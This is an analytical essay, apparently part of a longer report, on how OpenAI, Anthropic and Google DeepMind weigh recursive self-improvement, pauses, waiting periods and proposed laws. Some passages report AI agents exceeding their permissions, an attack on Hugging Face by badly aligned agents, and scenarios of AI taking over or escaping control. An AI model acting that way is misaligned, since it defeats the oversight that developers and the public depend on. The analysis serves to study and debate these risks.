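In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but nobody outside the company could examine the model for faults. Pachocki said that after OpenAI upgraded an internal model, answers to long-standing problems began arriving one after another in a single staff message thread, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October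 but halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

Most of these gaps came from caution, but a developer that delays a release while it continues training widens the gap between its own models and those available to the public. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and separately limited its own use of one model while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Of the two measures, only the limit on internal use directly slows self-improvement.

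### Iterative deployment without the public

In 2023 Altman applied the idea of gradual deployment to systems that people outside OpenAI could try. By July 2026 the company also used "iterative deployment" to describe limited, monitored use by its own staff. It applied the term to the unusually persistent model whose failures led the company to pause access, which it later restored.

Real use still reveals faults that tests miss, so this part of the original argument still applies after the change. OpenAI reasoned that test conditions never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Both points apply to use by employees as well as by customers.

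But small-scale use is worse at finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 sessions and staff run 2,000 sessions a week, they will wait about 50 weeks on average to see it. In a product with a million sessions a day, the fault would appear about ten times on the first day. Employees also have little reason to try fraud or weapons research, so the company learns less about misuse.

The argument that iterative deployment helps society adapt does not apply to a model used only inside the company. Nobody outside gets used to the system, lawmakers can't respond to it, and other organizations can't build defences against it. OpenAI's staff also did much of the checking themselves. The monitor could halt a session, but the employee using the model, who wanted the work finished, then decided whether the alarm was false. OpenAI wrote that it had made the first version deliberately conservative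 and was still tuning it to cut unnecessary interruptions, which is sensible engineering.

### Promises and thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to slow down or change course under certain conditions. The promises differ in what triggers them and in how much outsiders can verify.

| Brake | Trigger | Action | Who decides | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first | OpenAI stops competing and assists it | OpenAI | Anyone can see whether it does so, but not how it judged the odds |
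| Altman's promise (2023) | The balance of benefits and harms from release shifts | OpenAI significantly changes its deployment plans | OpenAI | Nobody, because he gave no measure |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model reaches a set level of dangerous ability | OpenAI adds safeguards | OpenAI, from its own tests | Outside testers, if OpenAI gives them access |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | Models outrun Anthropic's ability to keep them safe | Anthropic pauses development | Anthropic | Readers of its published assessments, in part |
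| The same policy after February 2026 | No automatic trigger for a pause | Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades itself | Anthropic | Readers of its published assessments, in part |

The commitment in OpenAI's charter to assist a leading project suits a world in which one project pulls far ahead, as in the classic picture of a hard takeoff. In 2026 several companies were within months of one another, so it was hard to say which one OpenAI should assist. To act on the commitment, OpenAI would also have to admit that a competitor was both ahead and careful enough.

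The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy tie their rules to capability thresholds. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay deployment or development unless certain protections are in place. For example, a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would need protections that stop customers from easily getting that help.

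Most tests for these abilities are much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposed pairing each threshold with the hardest test that a developer could run in principle, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Without such tests, a developer whose models pass all the easy ones has to rely on its own judgement.

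Thresholds also depend on gradual progress. If a developer tests every few months and an ability appears between tests, staff may use the model for weeks before they know it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI had some warning with Astra, because preliminary findings in August suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached that level, it still released the model, but with restrictions.

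Altman acknowledged that month that the industry's older frameworks had focused more on releasing models than on developing them. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case" before any frontier training run of a certain kind that it expects to raise capability meaningfully. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The decision therefore comes before the model exists, as it should if internal use is dangerous. But OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

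Anthropic has loosened its policy more than once. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time its models reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without fully defining ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic answered that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also included tests for early warning signs, which the new policy lacked.

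The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, which quotes him, accepts his logic but finds it worrying because if a sound argument can remove a brake as soon as competition makes it hard to keep, the brake will be missing when it is most needed.

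### The pauses of August and September 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and the preliminary findings about Astra. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments, have testers attack its systems, and expand monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while smaller ones continued, and restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

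PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that, according to OpenAI, the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The original case for gradual release largely left out this danger because it assumed that models would cause harm outside the laboratory.

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told staff in September he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. No joint pause followed that month. Instead, OpenAI unilaterally stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after further incidents in which agents had exceeded their permissions. It later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

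These pauses are better evidence of restraint than any policy document, because OpenAI stopped valuable work. But both came after something had gone wrong, and pausing after an accident is useful only if the accident is small enough to survive. Outsiders also learned what had happened only when the company chose to tell them.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive gave two reasons for slowing down before another accident (Amodei, 2026). He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

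He called his remedy pacing, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Studying alignment on the models of that year, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 models had become an almost endless source of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

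This follows from Anthropic's original argument for frontier research, which was that the company needed stronger models because weak ones did not show the problems that mattered. But once its models did show those problems, researchers had more to gain from spending more time studying them than from getting the next model.

The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would help make the other two possible, because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

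In his second essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a law:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models and audit companies, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
3. Embedded evaluators check how companies carry out their safety work.
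4. Developers wait before they use a much stronger model to improve its successors.
5. Regulators can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of ability without matching protections.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets these out in detail. They apply the brakes inside the laboratory, where the older frameworks were weakest.

Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. He noted that self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. AI companies have long used models for small jobs such as filtering data, which he considered unremarkable. But he thought it would be dangerous to let a model build its successor without human involvement or understanding. The waiting period was meant to draw a line between the two. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he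 compared it to a control rod in a reactor, which recalls Yudkowsky's use of Fermi's pile.

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research meant to make future systems more capable, but could still use it for safety and security work. It had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data.

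Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued.

### How much a waiting period slows progress

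If a developer produces a new frontier model every 120 days and stops all work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait makes each cycle about 12% longer. A 60-day wait makes it 50% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer.

Those figures overstate the slowing, because research continues during the wait with the previous model's help. The developer loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the previous one, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days.

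| Length of wait | Cycle is longer by, if all work stops | If the new model makes research 10 times as fast | If it makes research 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| 60 days | 50% | 45% | 17% |
| 90 days | 75% | 68% | 25% |

The last column is closer to the present. Anthropic's models have gained about 14 points a year on the capabilities index, and each point may have added about 9% to engineers' productivity. At those rates, a model is about 1.5 times as useful as one four months older, though that estimate is probably too high. The true delay would be smaller still if the developer used the wait for testing it had to do anyway.

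So the waiting period slows research only a little while AI adds little to it, and more as the feedback gets stronger. That is useful in a brake, because slowing down would matter most in a real runaway. In the earlier worked example with *e* = 1, the tenth doubling takes less than a day. If every doubling needed a new model, and each model needed the help of the one before it, a 60-day wait would stretch the tenth doubling to about two months and give people time to examine the result.

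A 60-day wait before using each new model could lead developers to train fewer models and make each one a larger improvement over the last. Researchers would have more time with each model, but successive models would differ more, so lessons from one would be less likely to hold for the next. The law would also need to distinguish research that makes models more capable from research that makes them safer, which is hard because much research does both.

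### OpenAI's alternative

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting ability rather than speed, with developers agreeing not to pass certain levels of "perplexity" until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, and The Free Press Journal lists what the company observed as that figure fell.

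| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data | Abilities |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Pachocki expected new abilities but did not know which |

A shared scale such as perplexity would let companies agree on a stopping point before they reached it. But perplexity doesn't show which abilities a model will have at that point. Pachocki admitted that nobody could have known in advance at which levels earlier abilities would appear, and that OpenAI might not be testing for the next ones.

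The scale also misses much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training in that time, so a limit based on perplexity alone might never have taken effect. The figure has been falling again since GPT-5.3. It was much lower by GPT-6.2 and is lower still for the next internal model. The measure is now more useful than it would have been in 2024, and it gives outsiders a rare view of how far ahead OpenAI's internal systems are.

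On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the idea in more general terms. OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposed that, before passing the first threshold, developers show they can still monitor their models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a different brake, in which the world might agree to cap annual growth in frontier capability.

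OpenAI's newer proposal has no agreed milestone, no agreed way to measure it, and nobody to verify it, IBTimes Australia reports in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters. It also gives government no role, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. Amodei's plan is easier to turn into a rule because anyone with access to a company's records can count days.

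### Too little, and hard to check

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought Anthropic's 14-day waits were almost worthless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits would then add only 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thought 85 km/h was more accurate than 50, and he wanted Anthropic to stop the car.

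His arithmetic is fair to the experiment, which Amodei himself called a "first small step". By the same arithmetic, the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for, if the feedback is strong enough for the waits to have nearly their full effect.

Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. Amodei rejects the comparison because he believes that companies can build AI safely and that a halt would let authoritarian states build it first. He promised to stop if he came to believe safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Amodei would discover this in time.

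Even the modest steps are hard to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and Tech Trenches found no sign that anyone independent checks the 14 days or records which jobs use the new model. In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. This is some evidence of the delay, since a false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties.

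Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if they had enough access. METR, while embedded at Anthropic, estimated how fast progress was accelerating, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in but thought they had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. But an evaluator mainly needs records of which model ran which jobs to check a waiting period, and a company could share those without revealing how its training works.

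### Whether the rules protect the leaders

Some critics think the proposed brakes go too far and would protect the companies that already lead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to shape the rules in its own favour. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. Whatever their motives, a company that has just raised more than $80 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and a three-month wait more easily than a challenger still trying to reach the frontier.

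Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small developer would not face them until it had nearly caught up. In one respect they would burden the leader most, because it would have to leave its newest model unused, and that model gives it the largest advantage. The fixed costs of testing and audits are the stronger part of the objection, but a law could reduce them by basing the requirements on a company's size as well as its models' abilities.

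Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI did not address how to align the officials who could switch it off. He called the plan "Skynet with a press office", according to Freedom Bunker. A regulator with power over training could favour some companies or act on political grounds. Amodei proposes clear procedures and keeping companies liable in court for careless harm, which would limit this risk but not remove it.

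Anthropic had also lobbied for a weaker law shortly before. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill the company had circulated in Washington leaked in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only if the model threatened an imminent disaster that would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei's November essay asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas. After the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state law. It is therefore uncertain how closely the bill the company would finally support would match the essay.

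### Rivals who do not slow down

Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Anthropic kept selling new products, though, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay.

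Google did not visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reported that Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Frequent releases follow the original case for gradual deployment, since they keep the public close to the frontier. But if Google's internal research sped up while Anthropic waited, Anthropic's restraint would do less to slow the field.

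A law could hold American companies to the same pace, which would remove that problem within the United States but not abroad. If a legal wait made American model cycles 75% longer, the most that the earlier calculation allows, and Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month American lead would disappear in about 14 months and a twelve-month lead in about 28. At a more realistic 25%, the same leads would last two and a half years and five years. Chinese developers would probably take longer to catch up if part of their progress comes from copying American models, because there would be fewer new ones to copy.

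Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking agreement with the Chinese government on safety. In September the United States took steps to set up a hotline with China so that each government could warn the other of AI incidents. The hotline would not limit how fast developers in either country can advance AI.

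## Whether developers rejected the premise or set it aside

Even someone who thinks a hard takeoff is likely might keep building AI for fear of losing a lead to China. So a company that builds frontier models may think the classic picture of a hard takeoff is false, or may think it could well be true and build anyway. The difference matters because a company that has good grounds for rejecting a danger doesn't need a plan for it, while one that has merely stopped planning for it still does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published forecasts that help to show which view they hold.

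### Four attitudes to a claim

A developer can take any of four attitudes to each of the five claims in the classic picture:

1. Denying it. The developer says the claim is false and adopts a strategy that would fail if it were true.
2. Leaving it open. The developer grants that the claim may be true but plans much as if it were false.
3. Planning by trigger. The developer names a sign that the claim is coming true and says what it will do when it sees that sign.
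4. Affirming it. The developer expects the claim to be true and plans on that basis now.

A company that leaves a claim open behaves much like one that denies it, so a reader can tell which it has done only from its statements. An essay published under the company's name is better evidence of its policy than an interview with its chief executive, though the executive may be franker in the interview.

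### OpenAI's changing forecasts

Altman's early views were close to the classic picture. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Time reports that he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic.

In his 2023 essay for OpenAI, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", Sam Altman wrote that progress after the first AGI might continue at the previous decade's rate for a long time. He treated AI that can speed up science as a special case. He thought an AGI able to accelerate its own progress might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and even if the transition started slowly, he expected it to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

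By December 2024, Sam Altman sounded calmer. He guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less, with "a long continuation" between it and superintelligence. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment, but it did not reject rapid change. In the same document, it said it expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years. It thought the resulting change would probably be greater than the change from the 1500s to today, and it gave no date for when that change would end. It also said it was open to being wrong about how progress would unfold.

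According to Fortune (2025), Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that scientists were already reporting two or three times their former productivity. He called researchers' use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", because no AI was yet rewriting its own code unaided. He also considered what would follow if people could do a decade's research in a year, or in a month. That would be a tenfold or 120-fold acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's title.

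In February 2026, Sam Altman said he expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought" and found this stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He based this on the models OpenAI was already using internally, but did not say which of his earlier, conflicting forecasts he meant. He was less worried about jobs. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* reports his view that they would change more slowly than some people predict. The two views are compatible, since laboratories can speed up while employers adopt new tools slowly.

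OpenAI's official statements moved in the same direction. In December 2025 the company said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. They thought automating everything would be dangerous, and wanted an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed.

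The strongest statement came in September, in Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026). Internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought that over the next few years, if development stayed on its path, gains would probably be at least as large as those since 2023 and AI systems would increasingly drive their own development. He feared that nobody was prepared. His wording is firmer about what could happen than about what will happen.

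On the same day, OpenAI published a second post, which shows that the loop was still far from closing. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, and that some teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved them. But researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

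### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic has changed its forecast less. In 2023 it wrote that feedback loops could make the transition "especially swift". It thought its overall view that progress would be rapid was more likely right than not, but admitted that it might be wrong and suspected that its own work on AI might bias it.

In June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic described three possible futures.

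| Future | What people do in AI research | What limits progress | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Supply the judgement or new ideas that models lack | Missing ideas, chips or electricity | Unlikely |
| Efficiency gains compound | Set directions and judge results | Whatever AI has not sped up, such as code review | Where the evidence points |
| Full recursive self-improvement | Oversee and verify the work of AI systems | Computing power, and how quickly AI finds more efficient methods | Plausible but not inevitable |

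Even the stalled future would bring large changes. Anthropic thought that 100 people with today's models could increasingly do the work of 1,000, and that with compounding gains this might rise to 10,000 or 100,000. It worried more about the two faster futures because they would leave governments much less time to prepare.

Anthropic was least certain about what would happen to alignment under full self-improvement. Models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop. Or the rare faults in today's models might compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. For example, a fault that affects 1% of a model's decisions would affect about 58% after ten generations if it became 1.5 times as common in each generation, but only about 0.1% if it became a fifth less common. Anthropic warned that people might not have the tools to tell whether faults were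 growing or shrinking.

Anthropic also expected the rest of society to keep its own pace. More intelligence cannot reveal a drug's effects over decades of use, or bring an election forward. Anthropic offered this partly as a reason why daily life might change slowly. But it also supports the claim that takeoff would be too fast for people to respond, because courts and parliaments would not speed up either.

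Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that one or two more years of scaling would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he wrote, AI could go from an amusing toy to the country of geniuses.

He nevertheless waited for evidence before recommending stricter policies. In 2023 and 2024 he thought the dangers were too unclear for detailed rules, so Anthropic asked mainly for transparency. After Mythos Preview revealed serious risks to cybersecurity, he wanted mandatory outside testing and government power to block a release. He would consider stricter measures if AI later came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He admitted that governments' early steps were already at least a year late. By November,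 before Congress could have passed his earlier proposal, he was also asking for controls on training and internal use.

### Continuity at Google DeepMind

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) stated their assumptions more exactly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They saw no fundamental barrier that would keep AI from exceeding human level. They thought it plausible that an AI would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030, and also plausible that automated research would start a runaway feedback loop.

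Their evidence on the loop was inconclusive. In their model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress keeps accelerating if *r*, the return to research effort after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, is above 1 (corresponding to a positive *e* in the earlier worked example). The estimates they cite put *r* at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be 1. For several other kinds of software, the middle estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model overestimates growth because it leaves out the need for experiments, but it also underestimates growth because it leaves out new chips.

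Alongside this possible runaway, Shah and colleagues assumed "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability does not jump relative to the inputs of AI development (computing power, data and research effort). They made no assumption about calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in a month, ability might leap within that month and still count as continuous, because research effort would have leapt too.

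Shah and colleagues used this distinction to answer Yudkowsky, whose 2008 post on hard takeoff gave five reasons to expect sudden progress, including feedback cycles and recursion. They agreed that these two could drastically accelerate progress over calendar time. But they doubted that any of the five would cause a jump relative to inputs, because thousands of researchers work on many separate problems, and a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks.

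Continuity of this kind helps people only if safety work also speeds up. At recent rates, a tenfold increase in computing power takes about 20 months. Suppose automated research produced an equal gain in one month, and that the safety work for such a step used to take the full 20 months. If AI does 90% of that work 20 times faster and people do the rest at their usual speed, the work takes 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 months, almost three times as long as the step itself. Shah and colleagues planned for AI to take on more of the safety work, which would help, but in this example they would also have to delay the next step or reduce the human share.

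They could accept some unpredictability in progress, as long as sudden gains were not too large, frequent or general. In the research literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. In both of the cases they described, developers had used roughly ten times as much computation or more.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor on AISI's hardened network looks too large by this standard, though that test had flaws and covered only one kind of task. Even so, a jump in hacking ability alone can be dangerous.

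### The five claims compared

The table classifies each developer's attitude from its own statements. Some of these judgements are debatable, especially where a company said different things in different years.

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement feeds on itself | Affirms (2023, and more strongly in September 2026) | Affirms for partial automation (2023, June 2026), leaves full self-improvement open | Plans by trigger: a runaway loop is plausible, so safeguards must be ready for quick use (April 2025) |
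| The passage is too fast for people to respond | Plans by trigger: slow development "when needed" (June 2026) | Plans by trigger: slow down if rivals verifiably do so (June 2026) | Plans by trigger: AI takes on more safety work if progress accelerates (April 2025) |
| Capability jumps | Denies (March 2025), less firmly by September 2026 | Leaves open (2023), though it reported smooth trends (June 2026) | Denies for general ability relative to inputs, allows a jump in calendar time (April 2025) |
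| One project pulls far ahead | Plans by trigger: its charter promises to assist another project (2018, repeated in 2023) | Leaves open between companies, plans against a lead by authoritarian states (November 2026) | Leaves open: rivalry between organizations is outside the plan's scope (April 2025) |
| There is one try | Leaves open: hopes to minimize such cases (2023), admits that some losses may be irrecoverable (March 2025) | Plans by trigger: sound the alarm if safety methods prove inadequate (2023) | Affirms for severe harm, defers new risks from superintelligence (April 2025) |

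The only claim any developer denied was that capability advances in jumps. It is also the most useful claim to deny, because without jumps a developer can hope to learn from each model before building the next. OpenAI became less firm in its denial when Pachocki described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He also wrote of further "capability jumps", though he may have meant large gains over several years rather than gains without intermediate systems.

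Of the developers in the table, Google DeepMind treats the one-try claim most cautiously. Shah and colleagues wrote that developers must decide how to prevent severe harms before those harms occur. But they planned only for the abilities that the next several increases in scale might bring, and left stronger systems for later. That is reasonable if they will have time to revise the plan as AI progresses.

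The most common attitude is to plan to act when some trigger occurs. This works badly against a fast takeoff because, as the earlier worked example showed, a developer that waits for a clear sign may have little time left to act. Some of the triggers are also vague. OpenAI's "when needed" includes no sign that an outsider could check, so a stricter reader could say that OpenAI leaves the question of speed open. Anthropic's condition in June was easier to recognize, but it depended on what rivals did rather than on how dangerous AI had become, and no developer will slow down if each waits for the others to do so first.

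### Whether these beliefs guided conduct

Forecasts of takeoff do not seem to have decided whether companies built frontier models, the largest decision they faced. Companies with different forecasts made the same choice, and none that changed its forecast changed course. OpenAI denied that capability advances in jumps, Anthropic left the question open, and Google DeepMind prepared for a possible runaway, but all three kept building stronger models and selling access to them.

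OpenAI's history is more telling than the comparison between companies, because its forecast changed a good deal while its argument from competition stayed the same. In December 2024 Altman expected a long period between AGI and superintelligence, and a month later he announced that OpenAI was beginning to aim for superintelligence. By 2026 he expected a faster takeoff, and OpenAI was concentrating its research on self-improvement. Pachocki said this was the only way to stay at the frontier. He gave much the same reason for OpenAI's decision, after about 2017, to seek far more computing power than it had planned. OpenAI had wanted to be at the frontier so that it could influence the effects of AGI.

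The table compares only frontier developers, so it excludes any organization that takes the classic picture as a reason not to build, which is roughly MIRI's position. The similarity of the three companies therefore shows that several forecasts are compatible with building, but not what persuaded each company to start.

Financial pressure is an obvious alternative explanation. In early 2025 OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and Time reported that the company projected annual losses could reach $14 billion by 2026, with no profit before 2029. A company with such losses needs investors, who expect growth. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike was a critic when he left, but he had seen how the company divided its attention.

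*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, regards recursive self-improvement as a distant prospect and suggests that frightening forecasts may help to raise money. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares when it published its June essay. A warning that Claude may soon build its own successor also implies to investors that Claude is very capable.

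In the essay, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have the option of a pause and expected to join one if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Fortune described the essay as urging an industry-wide pause, a stronger proposal that would have been against Anthropic's interest. The offer Anthropic did make requires nothing of it until rivals accept, and a joint pause would leave it near the top, so the offer is weak evidence of sincerity. It isn't evidence of insincerity either, since a company that truly feared a takeoff might make the same offer.

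### The developers' own explanation

The companies openly accept that competition drives them, and argue that dropping out would be worse. Altman and Pachocki wrote that commercial and national rivalry creates incentives that are "hard to escape". Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory alone would change who led without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing. It thought a real pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

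A charity that believed this argument would also build frontier models, so it is hard to tell from a developer's conduct whether greed motivates it. The argument works only if a careful company's entry reduces risk by more than the added competition increases it. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if a careless company leads and a 15% chance if a careful one does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of taking the lead, its entry reduces the risk by about 1.7 percentage points. The benefit disappears if the extra competition makes everybody hurry enough to add 1.7 points. Neither Anthropic nor Pachocki estimated these quantities in their essays, so readers have to trust that the benefit outweighs the added risk.

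Pachocki thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was defence, because people would need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and to stop hostile agents as they act. He also thought this training would help with alignment, since OpenAI's best alignment methods had come out of general progress in AI. Both reasons are plausible, but the race to train smarter models also makes attackers more capable, which increases the need for defence. Pachocki himself warned that defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

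He also gave an example of a belief about takeoff that did change OpenAI's plans. The company thought it could improve its models' mathematical research by focusing on it, but chose not to because self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. Expecting a feedback loop had made OpenAI work harder to build one. Good had drawn a similar conclusion in the 1960s. A company can therefore act on the premise of a hard takeoff and still speed up as a result.

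### Evidence from restraint

Some decisions are hard to explain by commercial interest. Anthropic kept the first Claude unreleased in 2022 and lost a good deal of money by it. The strongest example is its delay of at least six weeks before training its next model. In June Anthropic had tied any slowdown to what rivals did, but in November it delayed the model without an agreement and, by Amodei's account, without an incident. In between, he had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster. The delay followed this change in his forecast, as one would expect if the belief mattered. Still, Anthropic gave up much less by delaying than it would have by leaving the frontier.

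OpenAI's restraint is harder to interpret. In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month after further incidents, so either his forecast or the incidents could explain the decision.

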